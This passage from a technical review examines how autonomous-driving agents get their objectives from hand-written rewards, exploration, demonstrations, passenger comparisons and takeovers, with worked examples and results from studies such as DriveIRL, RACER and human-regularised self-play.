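Bu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Traversability Learning with Online Prototype Adaptation for Off-Road Autonomous Driving*, took examples of impassable ground from a laser-based obstacle detector and counted everything a human driver had crossed as safe. During a drive, their system keeps a list of typical ground types it has crossed and scores the ground ahead by its similarity to them. After training on spring and summer data, a version with a fixed list classified 34.5% of impassable ground as passable in autumn and winter. Updating the list during the drive cut this to 19.4%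 but raised the share of passable ground rejected from 1.4% to 5.1%. A vehicle with this system drove 5.5 kilometres off road at an average of 27 km/h.

Bu and colleagues acknowledge that treating all driven ground as safe is somewhat subjective. A driver may have crossed a patch by mistake, or avoided a good one out of habit. Their similarity score also doesn't measure how rough the ground is.

The same gap exists for speeds. On a 200-metre trail, the cost that Guaman Castro and colleagues measured rose steadily with speed, from 0.038 at 3 metres per second to 0.106 at 10. The cost their network predicted rose from 0.093 to 0.201 at 7 metres per second, then fell slightly to 0.195 at 10. The researchers attribute this to a lack of fast driving in the training data. Slowing from 10 metres per second to 7 would therefore not have lowered the predicted cost for a planner that relied on the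 network. Driving at higher speeds would supply the missing data but would risk a real crash.

### Deciding what counts as a cost

The accelerometer measures vibration, but people have to decide that vibration is bad. Guaman Castro and colleagues chose the range of 1 to 30 cycles per second because it best matched the difficulty ratings three people gave to 220 five-second recordings. The correlation was 0.66, so vibration in this range accounts for a little less than half of the variation in the ratings. The range also leaves out the slow motions that contribute most to motion sickness. The cost includes only vertical motion, so throwing a passenger sideways in a flat bend does not increase it.

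Hindel, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments*, replaced the hand-made vibration formula with a learned comparison. A person first drives the robot for five minutes on smooth, easy ground, such as asphalt. The robot then scores other ground from 0 to 1 by how closely its motor and motion readings resemble those from the smooth ground. The planner multiplies the length of each stretch by

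1 + (1 − score) × w

where w is a weight that the user can adjust. If w is 2, a metre of ground with a score of 0.5 counts as two metres, so the robot will accept a smooth detour up to twice as long. If w is 0.5, it will accept one only 25% longer. The sensors supply the score, but people choose the reference ground and the weight.

Zhao and colleagues also set their trade-off by hand, with a weight of 0.8 for the risk of rolling over and 0.1 each for time and energy. *TravSUITE* (2026) needs no labelled images and reduced navigation errors by 80% while driving 5% faster. But it learns its costs partly through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a driver's preferences from example drives.

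Sivaprakasam and colleagues fitted their roughness measure to scores that a passenger gave while riding in the off-road vehicle. They later applied the same measure, without the suspension readings, to data from a motorised wheelchair. Within five seconds, the system learned to distinguish rough cobblestones from smooth pavement. A wheelchair user may mind cobblestones more than that passenger minded a rough trail, but the sensor readings would not show this difference.

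## The case for taking comfort and style from people

An agent cannot learn from driving practice alone how much passengers mind discomfort. Two towns could have identical roads, cars and traffic, while passengers in one would rather arrive a minute later than brake hard and passengers in the other would rather save the minute. An agent exploring either town would collect the same experience, so it could not learn to drive differently in each. A designer who writes a comfort term has the same problem, because a weight that suits one town is wrong for the other. The right weight depends on the passengers, so the evidence for it has to come from them.

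This argument covers final preferences, not the highest speed a car can hold in a bend, which depends on grip and is the same whoever is on board. But people's driving also contains a lot that designers struggle to put into formulas. In *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022) describe a planner they built for a self-driving car in Las Vegas. They used human driving to learn only what they found hard to specify, such as how speed should change along a path and how much room to leave other road users. They write that when engineers tune such things by hand, an improvement in one area often makes another worse.

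### Finding the weights behind a human drive

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from driving to a reward. It looks for the reward function under which the recorded human drives look best.

Suppose a driver takes the 20-metre bend of the earlier examples, which is 31.4 metres long, at 8 metres per second. She could also have taken it at 6 or 10. Her reward is minus the time in seconds, minus w times the lateral acceleration in m/s², and the task is to find w. A common model, called maximum entropy, assumes that people usually choose drives with a high reward R but sometimes choose worse ones:

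P(drive) = exp(R(drive)) / (sum of exp(R) over all possible drives)

The table shows how likely each speed is for three values of w.

| Speed | Time | Lateral acceleration | w = 0 | w = 0.73 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s | 5.2 s | 1.8 m/s² | 8% | 32% | 81% |
| 8 m/s | 3.9 s | 3.2 m/s² | 29% | 43% | 18% |
| 10 m/s | 3.1 s | 5.0 m/s² | 63% | 25% | 1% |

Her actual choice is most likely when w is about 0.73. On this estimate, she would accept a delay of 0.73 seconds to reduce lateral acceleration by 1 m/s². But a single drive is weak evidence, since 8 metres per second earns the highest reward for any w between 0.44 and 0.94. Koev (2026), in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, points out that infinitely many reward functions make the same demonstrations optimal, including one that is zero everywhere. Recordings from bends of other sizes would narrow the range for w.

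Phan-Minh and colleagues applied the maximum-entropy formula to about 556 hours of skilled human driving. Their planner, DriveIRL, works in three steps.

1. It generates 50 to 150 possible paths in a typical scene, with constant accelerations from −5 to 1.5 m/s².
2. A hand-written safety filter removes dangerous paths. It assumes that all other vehicles brake at 3.5 m/s². The car must be able to follow the path for one second, then brake at 2.5 m/s², and still stay 1.5 metres behind the vehicle ahead.
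3. A neural network scores the remaining paths, and the car follows the best one. The network's inputs include the time to a collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead, the highest jerk and the highest lateral acceleration.

In 3,000 simulated test scenes, DriveIRL deviated from the human driver about half as much on average as a standard rule-based driver model did (2.2 compared with 4.5, on a measure that combines position and heading). It collided in 0.1% of scenes, compared with 0.5% for the rule-based model. But it scored lower on comfort, at 0.815 compared with 0.898 for the rule-based model and 0.984 for the human driver. The researchers think their comfort scores are too low because the simulator moves the car directly from point to point, which can exaggerate jerk. Still, the rule-based model did better in the same test, so learning from comfortable human driving did not guarantee a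 comfortable ride.

Another of their tests suggests that a planner must observe the car's recent motion. Removing the jerk input lowered the comfort score only from 0.840 to 0.825, but removing an input that joined each possible path to the car's last second of motion lowered it to 0.697. As with the two braking cars discussed earlier, whether a planned path is smooth or abrupt depends on what the car was doing just before.

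On the Las Vegas Strip, the complete system drove 6.9 of 8.5 miles by itself, and the operator took over only where the test rules required it. The training data contained no lane changes, and 90% of the scenes were on straight roads, so the study is better evidence about following other cars than about cornering.

### Asking which of two drives people prefer

A designer can also show people two drives, A and B, and fit a reward to their choices. The usual model, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, is

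P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

The difference in reward, R_A − R_B, is therefore the natural logarithm of the ratio of the number of people who chose A to the number who chose B.

Suppose two rides are equally smooth but one takes 10 seconds longer, and 73 of 100 passengers prefer the shorter one. The difference in score is ln(73/27), or about 1 point, so each extra second lowers a ride's score by 0.1 points. In a second comparison, the shorter ride includes a harsh stop, and 70 of the 100 now prefer the longer one. The longer ride is ahead by ln(70/30), or 0.85 points, even though it loses 1 point for time. A harsh stop therefore lowers the score by about 1.85 points, as much as 18.5 seconds of delay.

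The passengers did not even need to know how to drive. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, considers comparisons more reliable than demonstrations because people often cannot show a robot the best way to do something. But each comparison carries little information, since it yields a single choice, while a demonstration shows a person's action at every time step. Bıyık therefore lets the robot pick the questions it expects to learn most from. In the example above, asking whether passengers would accept three harsh stops to save one second would teach the robot little, since the model already predicts that fewer than one in 200 would.

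Muslimani and colleagues' alignment score helped designers tune rewards for a simulated moon landing. They also used comparisons to learn reward weights in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, adjusting the weights to maximise a smoothed version of the score. They compared this with the standard method, which uses the Bradley-Terry formula.

To teach fast driving, they used preferences over 1,429 pairs of solo drives to learn one weight, for progress along the track, and kept the rest of the reward fixed. The standard method learned a weight of 0.5 and the new one learned 7, compared with a default of 1. Across 552 cars, the trained agents' best laps averaged 277.7 seconds with the standard method's weight, 270.7 with the new method's and 276.0 with the default. The methods diverged because the reward could not explain some pairs. Pairs that the reward ranks badly wrong continue to affect the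 weight under the standard method but have little effect under the new one.

The researchers used 118 pairs to learn weights for overtaking and collisions in races against other cars. Both weights were 0.5 by default. When the preferred drives were aggressive, the overtaking weight rose to 2.7 and the collision weight fell almost to zero. The resulting agents hit other cars and left the track more often than with the default reward, without finishing significantly higher. When the preferred drives were timid, the collision weight rose to 2.4 and the overtaking weight fell to zero, and the agents avoided collisions but finished lower.

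The researchers labelled the solo drives by lap time and the races by signs of aggression, such as collisions and overtaking attempts, rather than by people's opinions of the drives. The experiment is good evidence that comparisons can produce distinct driving styles, but it doesn't show which style a passenger would choose.

Comparisons are also now used to refine end-to-end driving models, in which a single network turns camera images into a planned path. These models usually learn first by imitation. In their survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that two paths can be equally close to a human's although only one is smooth. Suppose a path has one point every half second. A car that is always 10 centimetres ahead of the human driver has the same average error as one that alternates between 10 centimetres ahead and 10 behind from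 one point to the next, but the second car's acceleration swings by about 1.6 m/s² either way.

A written rule can penalise such swings. According to Yang and colleagues, fixed rules more often miss whether a lane change looks natural or a car gives way at the right moment. DriveCritic, a system in their survey, therefore judges drives with a vision-language model trained on human comparisons. Other systems skip the reward model and train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected paths. TakeAD builds its pairs from moments when an expert took over from the car. VL-DPO uses a vision-language model to choose between paths, which saves human effort. But those choices are evidence about passengers only if the model can already predict what passengers like.

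### Staying close to a policy that imitates people

Anchoring combines imitation with exploration. Researchers first train a policy to predict what human drivers did, and freeze it. They then train a second policy by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departing from the first. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, measured the departure with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

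D = sum over all actions a of τ(a) × ln(τ(a)/π(a))

Here τ(a) is the probability that the imitation policy takes action a, and π(a) is the probability that the agent does.

Suppose the imitation policy brakes gently 90% of the time and hard 10% of the time when approaching a queue of cars. If the agent's probabilities are reversed, D is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9), or 1.76. If it brakes each way half the time, D is 0.37, and if it matches the imitation policy, D is zero. When both kinds of braking would avoid a collision, the penalty favours gentle braking, although nobody has defined "gentle". When only hard braking would prevent a crash, the reward for avoiding it can outweigh the penalty.

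Cornelisse and Vinitsky called their method human-regularised PPO, after a widely used learning algorithm. The agents practised in 200 traffic scenes and earned 1 point for reaching their destination. The imitation policy had learned from 30 minutes of human driving. In 10,000 new scenes with recorded human traffic, agents anchored to this policy collided in 14.7% of drives, compared with 27.3% for agents without an anchor, though they left the road slightly more often. Neither group was close to driving well, but the result suggested that very little human data could make self-play agents fit better into human traffic.

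### Thirty minutes of human driving

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) applied the idea on a much larger scale. An agent earns 1 point if it gets within 2 metres of its destination in time and loses 1 point if it collides or leaves the road. The reward has none of Gigaflow's terms for comfort, speed or lane position. The anchor learned from 200 nine-second recordings of expert drivers driving Waymo's cars by hand. The agents then practised for 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

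The researchers tested agents with and without the anchor in 10,000 new scenes with recorded human traffic.

| Measure | No human data | 30 minutes of human data |
|---|---|---|
| Drives with an at-fault collision | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Share of those collisions that changed the car's speed by over 24 km/h | 23.3% | 2.0% |
| Average distance ahead of or behind the human driver | 13.3 m | 5.6 m |
| Average sideways distance from the human's path | 2.4 m | 1.3 m |
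| Average length of a drive | 3.8 s | 6.4 s |

The researchers counted 213 at-fault collisions in the 10,000 scenes for the agent without human data, which supports the higher rate in the first row. Elsewhere, the paper gives this agent an at-fault rate of 0.5% to 1%, which would remove much of the difference in that row.

The last row shows how the bare reward affects speed. With their discount factor of 0.99, the point for arriving is worth 0.68 after 3.8 seconds and 0.53 after 6.4, so an agent without an anchor is rewarded for rushing. Cornelisse and colleagues observe that a human driver wants to arrive on time, not as early as possible. In their videos, the anchored agents also kept longer gaps, avoided cutting in and gave way at junctions.

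The researchers then trained agents on different numbers of traffic scenes, each with its own piece of map, and tested the agents in 200 especially difficult scenes. A drive counted as a success if the agent reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road.

| Practice scenes | Success, no human data | Success, 30 minutes | At-fault collisions, no human data | At-fault collisions, 30 minutes |
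|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 43% | 46.2% | 34.6% |
| 100 | 60% | 72% | 29.9% | 18.0% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 90% | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| 10,000 | 89% | 93% | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 | 91% | 93% | 4.9% | 2.6% |

Human data helped at every size, but practising in more places helped far more. Imitation alone did much worse. SMART, an imitation model trained on the same amount of human driving, succeeded in only 15% of the difficult scenes.

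In these tests, the recorded traffic could not react, which favours an agent that moves as the original driver did. When the researchers replaced it with rule-based cars that do react, agents with 50,000 practice scenes succeeded in 89% of drives with or without human data, but human data still reduced at-fault collisions from 3.8% to 2.8%. The benefit is probably real, but smaller than the main results suggest.

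Cornelisse and colleagues propose anchoring to replace extensive reward tuning, which they call brittle and labour-intensive. Their results support this for behaviour towards other road users. But they still had to choose a weight for the anchor penalty, 0.075, and they did not measure jerk or collect passengers' ratings. Their simulator lets a car switch from accelerating at 8 m/s² to braking at 8 m/s² within a tenth of a second, a jerk of 160 m/s³. Any smoother driving has to come from the anchor, and they did not measure how much smoothness it added.

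A larger anchor can make agents more humanlike. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACER*, used a traffic model trained on a large set of recordings, which sees every road user in the scene. On the Waymo realism benchmark, their agents scored 0.741, compared with 0.716 for human-regularised PPO and 0.710 for self-play without human data. (These scores appear to use a newer scale than Gigaflow's 0.62, since recorded human driving scored only 0.72 on the older one.)

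The form of the human signal also mattered, because realism did not improve when Chang and colleagues rewarded agents for actions that were likely under the traffic model. If 60% of drivers pass a parked van on a wide line and 40% on a narrow one, such a reward is highest for an agent that always takes the wide line. The divergence penalty preserves both habits because it requires agents to match the whole distribution of actions. Chang and colleagues also found that the reward for reaching a destination encouraged unnatural acceleration. Once the penalty kept agents close to the traffic model, the researchers could remove that reward, and realism improved slightly.

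### Faster than the experts, on the experts' lines

Engineers who test racing car set-ups in simulation need a fast agent that drives like a professional, because a set-up that suits an inhuman style is no use to the team. Ju and colleagues therefore trained an agent to maximise progress while keeping a reward for imitation above a minimum level. Training adjusts the weight on imitation automatically. The imitation reward is exp(−kd²), where d is the distance from a reference line modelled on professional drivers' laps and k is a constant. This reward depends on the car's path but not its speed, so the agent can find better speeds.

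On one world championship circuit, the agent averaged 66.2 seconds on its best laps and 0.29 metres from the reference line. An agent with no imitation reward took 67.2 seconds and strayed 0.77 metres. Another method followed the experts more closely, at 0.13 metres, but took 66.8 seconds. As in Subosits and colleagues' experiment, guidance from a professional's path helped an agent drive faster than it had through exploration alone. At two points on the lap, the human driver lifted off the throttle before braking, and the agent gained time by keeping it open.

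### Faults, mixed styles and other vehicles

Demonstrations also contain mistakes. When Cornelisse and Vinitsky replayed the human drivers' estimated actions in their simulator, cars left the road in more than 12% of cases, partly because the recordings were noisy. Their trained agents left the road in only 2% to 4% of the practice scenes, because they lost the reward for arriving when they did. But practice corrects only the faults that reduce the reward. If the human drivers follow other cars too closely and this rarely leads to a collision in the simulator, the agent may keep the habit.

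Recordings from many drivers are also hard to learn from because driving styles differ. If half the drivers take a bend at 2 m/s² and the other half at 4, a single reward fitted to all of them may favour 3, which none of them chose. Koev describes how inverse reinforcement learning on such data can produce an arbitrary average or settle on one of the styles. When a minority of the demonstrations are reckless, the learned reward partly reflects that recklessness and collisions become more frequent. Koev's remedy is to add a term for the car's effect on its neighbours and let the designer choose how considerate the car should be. This makes the choice explicit, but it means the designer is again writing part of the objective.

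A demonstration also depends on the vehicle. Ju and colleagues note that even modest changes to a racing car's set-up can make an imitation policy fail, despite training on plenty of expert data. Similarly, the pedal movements that stop an empty van smoothly will stop a full one too late. A learned reward should transfer better than copied actions. An agent could reuse a car's estimate of 0.73 seconds per m/s² in a bus and learn through practice how to steer and brake it, though standing passengers would probably want a higher weight.

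### Passengers do not want what drivers do

Inverse reinforcement learning and anchoring both use the way people drive as evidence of how they want to be driven. A theory described in *Should my automated car drive as I do?* gives some reason to expect the two to match. It holds that each driver keeps factors such as safety margins within a personal comfort zone. If so, a car that copied the driver would stay within that zone.

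Most of the evidence points to a gap between how people drive and how they want an automated car to drive. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, found that people tend to want a significantly more defensive style than their own. People preferred the style they believed was theirs, but they actually drove more aggressively. A customer who asks for a car that drives like her may therefore be unhappy with an accurate copy of her driving.

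Other experiments partly support this. In the simulator study *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), only some participants liked a car that mirrored their own driving. Most preferred a passive style that adapted its position in the lane to oncoming traffic. *Holistic Vehicle Instrumentation for Assessing Driver Driving Styles* describes an experiment by Yusof and colleagues in which assertive and defensive drivers preferred a defensive automated style overall, though preferences varied somewhat with how they drove themselves. In *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation on drivers’ lane changing*, drivers preferred the more automated of two systems, although its lane changes were quite unlike theirs. The lane changes may have had little to do with that preference, since the system also spared drivers from intervening.

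In the bend example, the driver's w was about 0.73. If she would give up more than 0.94 seconds per m/s² as a passenger, the best speed for her is 6 metres per second instead of 8, and a car that learned from her driving would take every such bend too fast for her. Asking her to compare rides would reveal this, provided she could feel them. The people who rated Hazra and colleagues' videos could not feel the rides.

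But her answer might change. Basu and colleagues found that preferences depend on the driving situation, and the 2024 simulator study raises the possibility that people will accept more aggressive driving as they come to trust automated cars. A comfort weight learned from first-time riders may need updating after a year.

### Checking a learned reward

The reward fitted to the 100 passengers' choices has no penalty for crashes, because the passengers never compared a ride that ended in one. It subtracts only 0.1 points per second and 1.85 points per harsh stop. If a child runs into the road, the agent loses 1.85 points for braking hard but nothing for hitting the child, so an agent trained on this reward alone would learn not to brake. More comparisons of ordinary rides would make the two weights more precise but would not add a penalty for crashes.

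The gap is easy to see in a formula with two terms. In a neural network with thousands of parameters, a designer would have to look for it by scoring test drives. The checks that Knox and colleagues applied to written rewards also work on learned ones. A designer can calculate whether a learned reward ranks a crash above staying parked without understanding how the network produced either score. In Muslimani and colleagues' aggressive races, the near-zero collision weight was visible only because the reward was a sum of named terms.

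Learned rewards can also work poorly where nothing dangerous is involved. For the simulated moon landing, Muslimani and colleagues learned reward weights from one person's 148 comparisons. The resulting agents landed on the pad in 70% of attempts with the new method and 50% with the standard one. Agents trained on the task's original hand-written reward succeeded every time. For a simulated hopping robot, they trained neural-network rewards on thousands of comparisons per person, and the resulting agents scored less than half as much as agents trained on the true reward.

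Scores for human likeness also have loopholes. Chang and colleagues found that the Waymo realism benchmark penalised a car for driving straight on, legally and safely, because the recorded driver had turned into a car park. If sensor noise makes a recorded car appear to leave the road or hit something, an agent scores higher by repeating the error, and training it to maximise the score could teach it to do so.

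Designers can limit these risks by keeping a written rule for collisions and using human data for the rest. Cornelisse and colleagues' agents lose a point for every crash, however humanlike. DriveDPO, another system in Yang and colleagues' survey, combines similarity to human driving with rule-based safety scores, so it rejects paths that look human but are unsafe. Phan-Minh and colleagues measured the effect of such a rule by switching off DriveIRL's safety filter. The comfort score rose slightly, from 0.815 to 0.830, but collisions increased from 0.1% to 0.3% of scenes and tailgating from 0.6% to 1.7%.

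## Where the views part: what exploration can reveal and what it costs

Most of the systems described so far combine written reward terms, exploration and human data, so the three views rarely compete directly. The views differ on whether exploration can ever teach an agent something that its signals leave out, and on whether what it does teach is worth the crashes.

### Three ways to stop at a red light

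A car travelling at 10 metres per second towards a red light has to stop at the line, 25 metres ahead, in exactly five seconds. The table compares three ways to do this. The reward is one point per metre, and the last column discounts it by a factor of 0.9 per second.

| Drive | Hardest braking | Sum of all changes in acceleration | Reward | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes at 2 m/s² throughout | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 25 | 22.2 |
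| Brakes at 3.3 m/s² in the first, third and fifth seconds, coasts in between | 3.3 m/s² | 20 m/s² | 25 | 21.9 |
| Holds its speed for a second, brakes at 6 m/s² for a second, rolls for a second, then brakes at 2 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 16 m/s² | 25 | 22.4 |

All three cars stop at the same place and time without hitting anything. Without discounting, their rewards are equal, as they were for the steady car and the pedal-pumping one in the background section. With discounting, the third car earns the most because it covers one metre two seconds sooner than the steady car. An agent would brake three times as hard to earn that extra reward, and more practice would only reinforce this behaviour.

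Exploration can teach an agent how the car responds and what the given signals pay, but not whether anyone minds the jerk.

Supporters of exploration can reply that the example is artificial. On a real road, pumping the brakes wears them out, and braking at 6 m/s² leaves little grip in the wet and raises the risk of a rear-end collision. If the simulator includes these effects and the reward covers them, the three returns differ and the steady drive may earn the highest. This reply is correct, so the argument applies only to the part of smoothness that serves no other goal. Only experiments can show how large that part is.

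### "Reward is enough" and the reply

The general dispute predates most of the driving studies. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its abilities can arise from maximising a reward in a rich environment. A squirrel that only minimises hunger still needs to recognise good nuts, handle them, and remember where it hid them. The researchers note that a designer could obtain any behaviour by rewarding it explicitly, but their stronger hypothesis is that abilities appear without separate rewards because a simple goal requires them.

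They also suggest that the choice of reward may matter little, since many different rewards would produce similar abilities. This supports exploration as a way to learn car control, but it also means that two agents with the same skill may use it for different ends. For example, Gigaflow's single network drove smoothly or harshly depending on its comfort weight.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to the use of a single number. They would give the agent a separate reward for each objective and decide on the trade-off explicitly. One reason is that a weighted sum cannot reach every sensible compromise. Suppose a car can make a journey in three ways:

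- 20 minutes with 10 units of discomfort
- 26 minutes with 5 units
- 30 minutes with none

With a weight of w minutes per unit, the middle ride beats the fast one only if w is above 1.2, and beats the slow one only if w is below 0.8. No weight satisfies both conditions. Yet a passenger who can tolerate at most 5 units and wants to arrive as soon as possible would choose the middle ride.

This problem comes from adding up weighted totals, and a designer can solve it while still scoring each ride with a single number. If the penalty is the time plus w times the square of the total discomfort, the middle ride is best for any w between 0.08 and 0.16. The agent then has to keep track of the discomfort so far, because the penalty for the next jolt depends on it.

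Vamplew and colleagues also note that a single number cannot represent a strict order of priorities, in which no gain in comfort can make up for the slightest loss of safety. This limitation matters less for driving than it seems, because every journey carries some risk and a car that put safety strictly first would never drive at all.

On safe speed, the racing results support Silver and colleagues as far as grip is concerned, because agents rewarded for progress found the limit in each bend. Agents could also learn to slow down for a child who might run out, if children sometimes do so in the simulator. But they cannot learn from practice how much risk to a pedestrian is acceptable to save a passenger a minute, because that is a trade-off between two people's interests. Vamplew and colleagues, using a self-driving car as an example, argue that its engineers are usually neither ethicists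 nor lawyers, and that other people should choose the trade-off after seeing the options.

Of the three aims, low speed loss is best suited to a single reward, because it can be measured as lost time and almost any driving goal gives the agent a reason to reduce it. The objection to a single reward applies here only when saving time uses more energy or adds risk.

The two papers disagree less about smoothness than their titles suggest. Silver and colleagues accept that a reward can combine several weighted objectives or come from human feedback, so they could include comfort in it. Neither paper claims that an agent would discover a passenger's taste from a reward that omits it. They still disagree about whether to merge comfort with the other objectives before training. If the designer keeps it separate, an agent can learn several policies in advance and switch when preferences change. *An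 LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* offers a simple version of this, in which passengers choose between driving modes, each with its own written reward. The comfort mode subtracts the square of the jerk at each step and adds at most 1.5 points for speed. If jerk is in m/s³, a jerk of about 1.2 cancels the whole reward for driving at the speed limit. The passenger's choice of mode gives the car some information about her, but the designer still decides what "comfort" means.

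### Human reactions as part of the experience

Those who favour exploration can best answer the information argument by letting people react during the drive and counting their reactions as reward. Silver and colleagues mention thumbs-up buttons and surveys as ways to handle goals that people recognise but can't define. The agent then learns by exploration how people respond, just as it learns how much grip it has.

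In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration on a real car, a small electric Renault. The agent saw one camera image, its speed and its steering angle. It earned reward for forward speed, and each drive ended when the safety driver took over, so its total reward depended on how far it drove before a takeover. After 11 drives and 15 minutes of training, it followed a 250-metre private road without a takeover, whereas a car that only drove straight ahead needed 11 takeovers.

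A drive ended if the safety driver took over or the car exceeded 10 km/h. Because of this speed limit, the agent never had to work out a suitable speed for a bend. The researchers chose continuous controls partly because discrete steps had made the driving jerky in simulation. They also recognised that takeovers become rare as an agent improves, which leaves it with less to learn from.

A takeover also doesn't show the agent how serious its mistake was. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Kendall and colleagues used, the agent loses at most about ten steps' worth of reward when the drive ends, whether the driver took over to avoid a ditch or because the car was lurching. A driver could teach comfort by taking over at every jolt, but the agent would then learn that a jolt is as bad as heading into a ditch.

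More recent work makes better use of each takeover. *From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses no reward function. When a person takes over, the method assigns a value of 1 to the person's action and −1 to the action the agent had proposed. Other actions get their value from the situations they lead to. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, an action that leads to a state worth 1 ten steps later would be worth about 0.9, apart from a small bonus for varied behaviour. The agent therefore learns to avoid both the mistakes themselves and the situations that tend to end in a takeover.

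In simulation, their agent reached its destination in 83% of test drives after 50,000 training steps, and a person was in control for about 14,800 of those steps. Three standard learning methods with a hand-written reward reached 44% to 77% after a million steps. Their agent had about 32 collisions during training, while the safest of the three methods had more than 7,000. The researchers then trained a real vehicle on a university campus for 100,000 steps at ten per second. After 80,000 steps, it completed its route among pedestrians and cyclists without help. The experiment shows that a car can learn to steer, yield and avoid obstacles from takeovers, but not that it can learn to do so smoothly, because the researchers did not measure comfort.

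### Why takeovers say little about comfort

Data from deployed cars suggest that people seldom take over because of an unpleasant ride. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) analysed takeovers in three Chinese cities. Navigation accounted for 35.8%, lane changes for 33.5% and avoiding obstacles for 22.3%. Braking, traffic signals and everything else made up the remaining 8.4%. Some of the lane-change takeovers may have been due to harshness, but a passenger who merely dislikes the braking will usually put up with it.

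Drivers also take over too late or unnecessarily. Ren and colleagues therefore shifted the recorded corrections earlier in half-second steps and trained a network to score the shifted paths alongside the model's own plans. They replaced a recorded path only if an alternative scored clearly higher. After training on 11,162 takeovers, the driving model succeeded in 81.6% of reconstructed scenes, up from 70.9%. A model trained to copy the drivers directly succeeded in 75.3%.

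Cleaning the data can remove the little information it contains about comfort. *DRARL* (2025) looks for the cause of each takeover among the surrounding road users and discards the case as "casual" if it finds none. It may therefore discard a takeover by a passenger who felt sick, since the positions of other cars don't show that. *Interactive Double Deep Q-network* (2025) keeps a written reward and has experts correct the steering at regular intervals, so the timing of a correction doesn't show when the driving bothered anyone.

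Ride ratings would address comfort directly, since a passenger can rate a safe journey badly. They also cover the whole ride, so they could capture discomfort that builds up over a longer stretch, which *RIFT* (2025) found that step-by-step scoring missed in simulated traffic. But a 15-minute ride at ten steps per second has 9,000 steps and only one rating. Suppose one extra harsh stop lowers the average rating by 0.2 stars, and ratings vary by about one star for other reasons. A company would need roughly 200 rides with the extra stop and 200 without it to detect the difference. A large fleet could collect these ratings in a day, but an agent could not try thousands of driving styles this way.

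Designers more often rely on ratings from other people's studies, which can lead to mistakes. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) penalises high jerk and cites De Winkel and colleagues' simulator study in support, although people in that study rated the pulses with higher jerk as more comfortable. The penalty may still be sensible, but those ratings do not justify it.

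Learning from human reactions answers the information argument in principle, because the reactions put the preference into the signal. But the preference still has to come from people, which is the argument's main point. An agent that explores passengers' reactions also has to give some passengers bad rides.

### Finding a limit by crossing it

Exploration has a more serious drawback when the agent looks for the highest safe speed, because it learns where the limit is mainly by exceeding it. On a real vehicle, that means a slide or a crash.

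*RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) reduced crashes during exploration by changing how the agent evaluates uncertain results. Most agents compare average returns. Suppose taking a bend fast earns 100 points in 95% of attempts and nothing in the other 5%, when the car crashes. The average is 95, so such an agent chooses this over a slower speed that always earns 90. RACER instead compares the average of the worst outcomes, for example the worst tenth. For the fast bend, half of that tenth are crashes, so the average is 50 and the agent chooses the slower speed.

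To account for crashes the agent has not yet experienced, the method also trains several networks to predict the full range of possible returns and pools their predictions. If four of five networks predict no crashes and the fifth predicts a crash half the time, the pooled chance of a crash is 10%. The average return is still 90, but the worst tenth of outcomes now consists entirely of crashes, with a return of zero. Disagreement between networks therefore makes the agent more cautious, whereas InDRiVE rewarded its agent for such disagreement.

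Finally, RACER starts with a low speed limit and raises it only while the worst-case figure keeps improving. The table gives results from two simulated off-road settings, each with 250,000 training steps.

| Agent | Rollovers, flat ground | Final speed | Rollovers, bumpy ground | Final speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method (SAC) | 287 | 5.9 m/s | 363 | 4.2 m/s |
| RACER | 69 | 6.8 m/s | 100 | 4.6 m/s |
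| RACER without the rising speed limit | 108 | 6.9 m/s | 152 | 4.7 m/s |
| RACER without the uncertainty estimate | 122 | 6.1 m/s | 165 | 4.6 m/s |

The cautious agent ended up faster than the standard one. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that the standard agent's networks use much of their capacity to model crashes. Caution helped up to a point, but agents that considered only the worst 5% of outcomes or less became much slower.

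On a real one-tenth-scale car, RACER failed twice during training, both times below 2 metres per second. The algorithm behind FastRLAP failed four times, twice above that speed, and its best lap took 5.9 seconds compared with RACER's 5.2. These counts are too small to prove much, but they agree with the simulations. Stachowicz and Levine say their method does not provide the safety constraint a full-size car would need, and a full-size car that rolled over 69 times while learning would not be usable.

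### Exploring within a safety budget

Other methods start from a safe but slow policy. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, give each drive a budget for a cost such as hitting obstacles. Before each action, the method makes a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the car takes that action and then follows the safe policy. It adds this estimate to the cost so far and compares the total with the budget. Suppose the budget is 10 and the car has used 6. The agent may go ahead if the estimate is 3, for a total of 9, but the safe policy takes over at once if the estimate is 5, for a total of 11.

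As the agent gathers data, the estimates become less pessimistic and it can explore more. The researchers prove that, under their assumptions, the expected cost stays within the budget throughout learning with high probability. They tested the method on a remote-controlled racing car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five training runs, the method earned about twice as much reward as the safe policy and stayed within the budget.

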